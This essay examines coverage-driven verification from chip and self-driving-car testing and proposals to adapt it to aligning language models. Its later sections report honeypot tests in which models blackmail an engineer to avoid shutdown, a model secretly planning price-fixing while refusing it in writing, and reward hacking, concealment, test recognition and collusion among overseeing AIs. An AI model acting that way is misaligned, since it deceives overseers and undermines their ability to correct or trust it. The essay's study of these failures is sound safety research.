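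*Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that nearly all failures involve six or fewer factors. It describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four: a white truck, the truck's height, its angle, and a brightly lit sky. Randomly mixing factors should produce most combinations of this size, but the timing may still not be right to expose the bug.

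Hollander would also test at the edge of the ODD. If a vehicle isn't meant to drive in snow, the team should still find out what happens when it starts snowing halfway through a journey. And engineers should look for warning signs that come well before a collision, such as another driver running a red light.

The third part of the remedy is a list of generic hazard patterns, an idea he takes from Jackson. These are problems that recur in unrelated systems, such as initialization, changes of mode and mistaken identity. In a hospital, mistaken identity could mean the wrong patient or the wrong drug. A tester applying the initialization pattern to the GPS device would ask what happens if it restarts halfway through a job. They would then try changing the battery between entering the coordinates and firing, without having to suspect this particular bug. Engineers can also generalize from known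 bugs. Hollander hopes that, with luck, the stationary robot might lead someone to think of an AV that stays parked in the path of a tsunami, and then of mudslides.

All of this still depends on somebody's list. If nobody includes wheelchair users, the chance of testing one is zero, however many runs the team does. Even if one did appear, the team would also need a checker that flags blocking the pavement as a failure. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) argue in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* that testers are less likely to repeat the designers' wrong assumptions, because listing the features of situations is quite different from designing the vehicle. The testers will still make mistakes of their own.

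In Foretellix's *Using Machine Learning to verify Machine Learning?* (2016), Hollander doubted that a program could come up with inputs that nobody had considered in training, such as the tsunami. By 2025 he expected AI to help generalize spec bugs and apply hazard patterns. That should lengthen the list, but a coverage grade doesn't show what is still missing from it.

### When the design has no parts

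Developers usually train an end-to-end driving system to imitate good human drivers, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Hollander joked in 2016 that machine-learning systems "have a resume but no spec" (Foretellix, 2016). According to his slides, developers of end-to-end systems start with almost no specification beyond driving like a good human, only more safely. They add scenarios and checks as they go, and these gradually become the specification.

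Machine-learning systems also have almost no modules to test separately. A reader commenting on the 2016 post about using machine learning for verification objected that this wasn't a new problem, since every complex system is hard to verify and designers could split a large model into simpler ones. Hollander agreed that testing the whole system from outside was the same job as before, but said engineers could no longer test module by module, measure coverage of internal states, or reason about what a fix would do. He thought splitting the model would make it easier to explain but probably less capable.

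*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the success of chip verification largely to composition. Engineers verify the components, then verify combinations of them at a higher level of abstraction, where they can ignore most of the internal detail. The paper compares this to a proof by induction. It says that nobody has yet adapted the method effectively to AI-based systems or computer-controlled machines, and suggests that this is a big loss. If the paper is right, some of CDV's success with chips came from a structure that driving networks lack.

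The paper proposes a "guardian", inspired by processors that guess what a program will do next. In these processors, separate logic detects wrong guesses and undoes their effects. In a car, a formally specified guardian would keep the learned driver within set limits, and safety testing could concentrate on this simpler part. The analogy is imperfect because a car can't undo a turn, so the guardian would have to step in before the mistake. Its specification could also have bugs.

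Engineers still have the verification plan. The network has no overtaking module to test, but they can test overtaking and divide it by side, speed and weather. These coverage divisions are a weaker substitute for real modules. Changing one module of a chip leaves the circuits in the others the same, whereas retraining a network to handle cut-ins may also change how it behaves at junctions. The team therefore has to rerun the whole plan after retraining.

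Coverage can also guide the repair. If the runs reveal bugs in cut-ins, developers train the system on more cut-ins, with the same variety that a tester would want: day and night, straight and curved roads, fast and slow cars. Imitation learning needs good examples, while reinforcement learning can use both good and bad ones. Hollander therefore calls training a "continuation" of V&V. In 2016 he suggested training on a verification environment's output, an idea he then called "somewhat-oddball". Foretellix now sells this approach, and its *Creating "Right-of-Way Violator" Scenarios for Synthetic Sensor Data Generation* describes using the company's constraint solver to produce more than 6,000 variants.

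This has some obvious dangers. Hollander warns in his 2017 post on sensors that if the simulator always draws a uniformly blue sky in dangerous scenes, the system may learn to be careful only under such skies. Too many emergencies in the training data can also distort normal driving. According to the 2025 perspective paper, systems may learn to do well only on the available test scenarios. A team that trains and tests with one generator could therefore fill every coverage bucket with passing runs and still have a system that drives badly.

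### Can machine learning do the checking?

Hollander's answer in 2016 was "mostly 'no'". He thought machine learning could group similar failures, help fill coverage holes and perhaps generate realistic inputs, but he thought people should still define what the system must do. In the 2017 post on learning and rules, he imagined replacing all hand-written checks with a learned checker that minimizes a total cost of accidents and delays. He argued that regulators would find this absurd because they want to see which scenarios and checks the manufacturer used. He admitted that he didn't know how best to connect rules to learned components. In his 2025 slides, AI similarly helps engineers write scenarios in a formal language that they can read and trust.

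He was more enthusiastic about DeepXplore, a tool by Kexin Pei and colleagues for testing neural networks. DeepXplore measures neuron coverage, the percentage of a network's neurons that at least one test input has activated. To find errors, it searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. It can calculate how to change an input to activate new neurons and provoke disagreements. Hollander considered this far easier than finding an input that reaches a chosen line of code in ordinary software.

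He objected in Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) that neuron coverage has the same weakness as code coverage. If developers forgot to train a network on driving on the left, the tests might activate every neuron without revealing the omission. He warned that a team could have "100% coverage on a very buggy system". Comparing networks doesn't solve this if all their developers forgot the same thing. DeepXplore's creators agreed that full neuron coverage doesn't guarantee that every possible bug has been found, but thought that independently trained networks would rarely all make the same mistake.

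Hollander's caution has held up well. In a page updated in June 2026, NIST says it is "far from clear" that neuron coverage has a significant relationship with correctness or safety in autonomous systems. NIST recommends measuring coverage of the input space instead, which is close to what Hollander wanted.

### Does more coverage find more faults?

Hawkins and Alexander's study, published by the University of York, tested this directly. A simple simulated car had to find a target on a road map while avoiding parked and moving cars. The researchers described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the previous junction to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

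The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. The random method simulated every map it generated and used the same computing time. Both methods ran each map seven times, each time with a different deliberate fault, such as halving the distance at which the car could see road markings. The researchers repeated the comparison five times.

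| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Faults found by the whole set of maps | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

More than doubling the coverage made only a small difference. In another experiment, coverage ranged from 38% to 68% and explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs found a fault (r² = 0.17).

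This result is disappointing for coverage, but not very damaging. The researchers had picked faults that were easy to trigger, so random testing had already found them all, and they had chosen the three distances mostly for convenience. About a third of runs had an accident even without a deliberate fault, which made the methods harder to compare. The guided method had a clear advantage of about 16 percentage points on two faults that mattered only during overtaking, probably because its maps required longer journeys. Both methods generated their maps at random, so the study doesn't count against random generation either.

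Choosing coverage buckets related to the likely faults seems to matter more than filling many of them. *ML And UVM Share Same Flaws*, an opinion piece in Semiconductor Engineering, similarly complains that constrained-random testing of chips reached states nobody had thought of, but engineers lost their sense of which ones were important.

Other studies are more favourable. NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering every combination of three factors found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing each missed some in at least one experiment. NIST develops tools for this kind of testing, so its list of studies may not be neutral.

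Neither the York experiment nor the studies that NIST lists show that higher scenario coverage predicts fewer crashes on real roads. To test that, researchers would need coverage results and crash rates for many separate software releases, and even Waymo doesn't drive enough miles to provide that data.

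## Can the method help to align language models?

Hollander's first answer, in July 2015, was close to "no". Foretellix's *Verifying friendly AI* (2015) introduced verification engineers to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. People then called such a system "Friendly AI". Hollander thought verifying one would be the most important verification project of all, but he assumed it required mathematical proof. A friendly AI might design a successor, which would design another, and engineers would have to show that each one stayed friendly. He said he lacked the background to help with that.

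Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term, had recommended formal verification and implied that chip engineers work that way. Hollander replied that they find most hardware bugs with CDV. In a Tel Aviv lecture that October, according to *MIRIx Israel, Meeting summary*, he described strong limits on formal verification at every level, from a small arithmetic component to an entire airport. Still, he expected CDV to contribute only indirectly. He thought domestic robots would have to choose between two bad outcomes long before any superhuman AI did, and that people who tested those robots might learn something useful.

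### Asking for a machine instead

Ten years later he was more ambitious. Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025) introduces a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities or better. People would tell an AGI to "build and verify a machine-for-X" instead of telling it to do the task itself. The machine might be an AV or a system for curing cancer. It can't radically improve itself, so every new version has to go through the same checks. AIs and people test it in simulated scenarios, measure coverage and write a safety case (a structured argument that the machine is safe enough to use), and people make the final decision.

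This would give people a bounded product to check, which should be easier than checking the AGI itself. But the proposal has large gaps. The AGI has to stick to the process and accept a human veto, and Hollander says nobody has solved this problem. An AGI that reliably obeys is much of what alignment researchers are trying to build. Hollander also admits that collusion between the AIs that design, test and criticize the machine could make the proposal fail. Some requests don't correspond to any machine, and a company racing its competitors may skip part of the testing.

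Several readers asked how he could call the method practical without a solution to scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives the people overseeing it. Hollander replied that scheming could in theory break any oversight method, and that his would still help in four ways:

- Coverage-driven tests catch most "specification gaming", a milder problem in which a system exploits loopholes in its instructions.
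- Simulations provide an outside check on reality for other methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.
- Logs and safety cases make spot checks cheap, so a schemer constantly risks exposure.
- Cheap spot checks strengthen defences against collusion, such as rotating the AIs or encouraging whistle-blowers.

This is a fair defence of the method's usefulness, but it doesn't really answer the objection. Closing loopholes won't stop a schemer, though spot checks might if the auditors can recognize sabotage in evidence the schemer helped to produce.

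### The result from Anthropic

Hollander's 2026 proposal is narrower. Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment* examines whether people can use CDV to train and test today's models. It builds on work by Anthropic, which tests its Claude models in "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, researchers trained a model on examples in which it resisted honeypots much like those in the test. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the responses to include reasoning about the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They then got the same improvement from very different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. That took only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about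 28 times less data.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Versions of a smaller model that started out better aligned also stayed better aligned than the others through a later round of reinforcement learning (RL), though this was a fairly gentle test because the RL itself targeted harmlessness. Anthropic says it can't yet rule out through auditing that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

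None of these experiments used a coverage map, and their results give mixed support for using one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail after training on artificial honeypots, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did. A map should help to expose such gaps. Anthropic also found that variety helped. Adding tool descriptions and varied instructions to simple training conversations gave a small but significant improvement on honeypots, even though the model never needed the tools. But the advice examples worked well even though they were few and unlike the test, which suggests that what each example teaches may matter more than how many situations the examples cover.

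### Stories for every bucket

Hollander wants a method that would work for an "AI CEO", an example he takes from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Such a model would learn through long-horizon RL, where rewards depend on the results of a long series of actions. A good chief executive withholds information and manages other people's impressions, so training for business success pushes the model towards behaviour close to deception. Hubinger has argued that this kind of training will tend to produce misaligned agents.

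The team first chooses the dimensions of its coverage map. Hollander suggests the type of temptation, the agent's role, what the agent knows, the severity of the situation, complicating factors, and the constitutional principle at stake. If each dimension had five values, there would be 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs of values. He would start by covering pairs, or even single values, and randomize everything else.

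The Foretellix post gives three buckets as an example. The figures are illustrative, not measured. Coverage here means the number of test runs divided by the number planned.

| Agent's role | Type of temptation | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI CEO | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |

The AI researcher clearly needs more training. The AI CEO has the lowest failure rate, but also the least testing. If the plan called for 1,000 runs per bucket, its 0.5% failure rate would come from about one failure in 230 runs, and a true rate of 2% would still be possible. It would be sensible to run more tests on the AI CEO before concluding anything.

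With a map in place, the work goes as follows:

1. Write a few training stories for each bucket, and train the model on them.
2. Test the model and record the results by bucket.
3. Where it fails, train it more on the general area of the failure, then test again.
4. Apply long-horizon RL.
5. Test every bucket again, because the RL may have damaged what the model learned earlier.
6. Repair the buckets that got worse. If that isn't possible, return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the RL, fix the problem there and repeat the RL.
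7. Decide whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

Suppose the AI CEO quietly colludes with a competitor on prices in one or two runs. The team varies the details of those runs to see whether this was a fluke and how far the problem extends. If the map already had a bucket for collusion, the model needs more or better stories about it. If nobody had thought of collusion, this is a spec bug, and the team adds new buckets and checks before retraining. Either way, the new stories should cover the whole area, because a model that learns to avoid only the exact failing cases may still fail in similar ones. The team should also confirm the repair on scenarios that the model hasn't seen in training.

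Running these tests would be hard. The AI CEO needs a simulated business world with competitors, regulators and a board, in which several months pass in a few minutes. Checkers have to judge vague offences such as hiding "too much", and many rules have exceptions.

In August 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents, Hollander described much the same process as a "rewind-fix-check loop" in Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*. The team goes back to the last checkpoint it trusts, tries a fix, and checks whether the fix still works after severe RL. Retraining from an old checkpoint is expensive, so he suggests splitting training into shorter phases and trying fixes first in a cheaper form that is easy to undo. The team also needs good tests throughout training, or it won't know which checkpoint to trust. He wants the checking model to come from a different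 lineage, since related models may miss the same problems.

Hollander acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He thinks the new part is doing this against an explicit map, so that the team adds dimensions and checks after each failure and counts whatever it has never tested as remaining risk. As of mid-November 2026, Foretellix's blog listed no newer post on the subject.

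### The missing doctor

The clearest use of coverage is in a medical example from the July 2026 Foretellix post on misalignment and bugs. A future AI system diagnoses and treats patients, and should take special care or call in a human doctor when a case is severe. In its training data, a doctor was usually present for the severe cases and absent for the mild ones. The system could therefore learn to be careful when a doctor is present, a proxy for the rule its developers intended.

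| | Doctor present | No doctor present |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe case** | Both rules: special care | Intended rule: special care. Proxy: routine care |
| **Mild case** | Intended rule: routine care. Proxy: special care | Both rules: routine care |

Nearly all the training cases fall in the two cells where the rules agree, so a system that learned the proxy would earn almost the same reward as one that learned the intended rule. Hollander writes that the proxy diverges from the intention only when a case is severe and no doctor is present. The rules also differ for mild cases with a doctor, but there the proxy leads only to unnecessary care, which a safety check would probably ignore. The proxy could harm a patient only in severe cases with no doctor.

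If that cell accounts for one case in 1,000, an ordinary test of 1,000 typical cases would include about one. Crossing severity with the doctor's presence and dividing the 1,000 runs equally among the four combinations would give it 250. Training on such cases would also break the misleading link. But all this depends on somebody having thought to include the doctor's presence in the map.

Hollander calls this failure goal misgeneralization, and places it among six kinds, which he illustrates with the same medical system:

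1. **Reward misspecification:** The system marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this earns reward and nobody said it was wrong.
2. **Goal misgeneralization:** It learns to be careful around doctors instead of with severe cases.
3. **Motivated reasoning:** It prescribes an overpriced treatment because the reward favours it, but gives a sincere medical justification.
4. **Knowing reward-satisfaction:** It knowingly falls below the standard of care to earn reward, and hides nothing.
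5. **Partial hiding:** It cuts corners and conceals this only where it expects somebody to check.
6. **Strategic deception:** It pursues a hidden goal over many episodes, recognizes tests and adapts its behaviour to mislead the testers.

He considers all of these bug-like except strategic deception. Random tests in unusual situations can often catch partial hiding, for example, because the system had no reason to prepare for them. He says less about how coverage would cure motivated reasoning.

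Hollander also compared his list, very tentatively, with the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's behaviour and risks. He found no clear examples of reward misspecification or goal misgeneralization, perhaps because developers remove them before release. Cases where the model knew an action was undesired were more prominent. In a business simulation, for example, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. So the failures that remain in the strongest models may not be the ones that coverage handles best.

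### A model that can recognize a test

Hollander says CDV is better suited to safety than to security. Safety engineers worry about accidents, and testing can help estimate and reduce how often they happen. A failure in one situation in a million may be an acceptable accident risk, but an attacker who knows about that situation can deliberately create it every time.

Hollander thinks that training a mostly aligned model to behave well in difficult situations is a safety problem, and that defending against an already misaligned model is more like security. Random variation makes it harder for a model to pass the tests by learning a few tricks. The team can also randomize technical details that might reveal a test. But he calls this an arms race, and concedes that none of it defeats a misaligned model capable enough to recognize a constructed scenario.

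A reader of the July post argued that, above a certain level of capability, the only coverage dimension that matters is whether the model is in an evaluation, and that an evaluation by definition can't test how the model behaves outside one. In the comments on the Foretellix post, Hollander agreed that testing the finished model isn't enough, but made three points in reply.

First, earlier checkpoints may be worse at hiding deception, so the team could test a series of them on pairs of scenarios that differ only in signs of oversight. If a gap in behaviour appeared between the paired scenarios and grew in later checkpoints, that would be a warning. The July post says without qualification that a model has to learn strategic deception incrementally. In the comments, Hollander says the technique works only if deception develops gradually in training and early versions can't already recognize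 the probe. Second, a model recognizes tests from many separate cues, and researchers can measure and reduce the differences between test traffic and real use. Third, engineers can use coverage to test the monitors and containment around a model without having to fool the model.

Hollander has proposed an experiment on the first of these points but hasn't run it. Researchers would leave a deliberate gap in the oversight of an RL environment, then use coverage to find and block the easy ways to cheat. He expects this to favour cheating that is more sensitive to oversight and perhaps better hidden. He wants to see whether comparing checkpoints would reveal it. He warns that the model might learn only to recognize the experiment's artificial cues.

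The design also suggests a danger in his main proposal, coverage-driven alignment. Repeatedly finding bad behaviour and training it away could create the same pressure to conceal it. This seems to be the strongest reason for keeping some tests entirely out of the repair loop.

### Tasks without a fixed map

An AV's operational design domain limits what its testers have to consider, but an AI CEO could run almost any business and choose almost any strategy, and each choice may bring new dimensions. Hollander calls this "dimension explosion" and says it is perhaps the hardest problem for his proposal.

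One answer is to verify the model separately for each type of business, such as vending machines or restaurants, on top of a general model that has already passed its own tests. He thinks this is possible in principle but perhaps too much work. Testers could also try a random sample of businesses, or organize the map by type of harm. The last option looks more promising, since price-fixing is much the same in a restaurant as in a vending-machine company. Testers would still need a list of harms, and a new strategy could cause a harm that isn't on the list.

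### Would good character be enough?

Another reader argued that coverage is largely unnecessary if Anthropic's approach works. Anthropic is trying to give Claude a good character, the reader said, and we don't expect chief executives to become more ethical with experience. But the reader thought coverage could help guard against deterioration during reinforcement learning.

Hollander replied that the aim is to find where the character training held and where it silently failed. He also argued that relying on character makes coverage more important, because "be of good character" doesn't explicitly cover price collusion or a rule that changes halfway through a project. This is a convincing case for testing, and Sonnet 4.5's uneven behaviour supports it. It is a weaker case for writing training stories bucket by bucket, given how well Anthropic's small set of advice examples worked.

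### What anyone has tested

Hollander calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result". He is fairly confident that parts of CDV will transfer to alignment, but says that the alignment side of his argument is reasoning by analogy and that nobody seems to be trying the approach. He reports no experiment in which a coverage map made a language model safer.

*V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (Foretellix, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. It counts test prompts that OpenAI publishes for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Hollander found 47 prompts for the general clause about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause about users who implicitly delegate authority to a tool's output, or for the six clauses about controlling side effects and confirming irreversible actions. OpenAI says it measures agentic behaviour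 with internal tests, so the gap may exist only in the public set.

The count shows that a coverage map can reveal missing tests, but it doesn't show that filling the gaps improves a model. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same amount of data, choosing the examples for one copy with a map and for the other at random. Somebody else would then have to write the final test. Doubling coverage made little difference in the York driving experiment, which is a good reason not to assume that the map would help.

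### Who would pay for it?

AV companies have strong reasons to test thoroughly, because authorities investigate accidents and a bad one can bankrupt the company or send somebody to jail. Hollander sees no equivalent for AI in general, and fears that companies will put "ship faster" ahead of costly verification. When an autonomous system does something unpredictable, it can be hard to hold anyone liable.

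Hollander suggests making an identifiable person or company answer for each AI agent, as Singapore's framework does with organizations that use agents. Whoever deployed an AI CEO could then use a coverage map, with an estimate of the remaining risk in each bucket, to show they had taken reasonable care. Insurers could use the same records to set premiums. Hollander says incentives are outside his expertise, and that this approach mostly applies to companies that deploy AI for a specific job, rather than to developers of general-purpose models. It would also be hard to apply in defence and general research, where there may be no obvious person or company to hold responsible.
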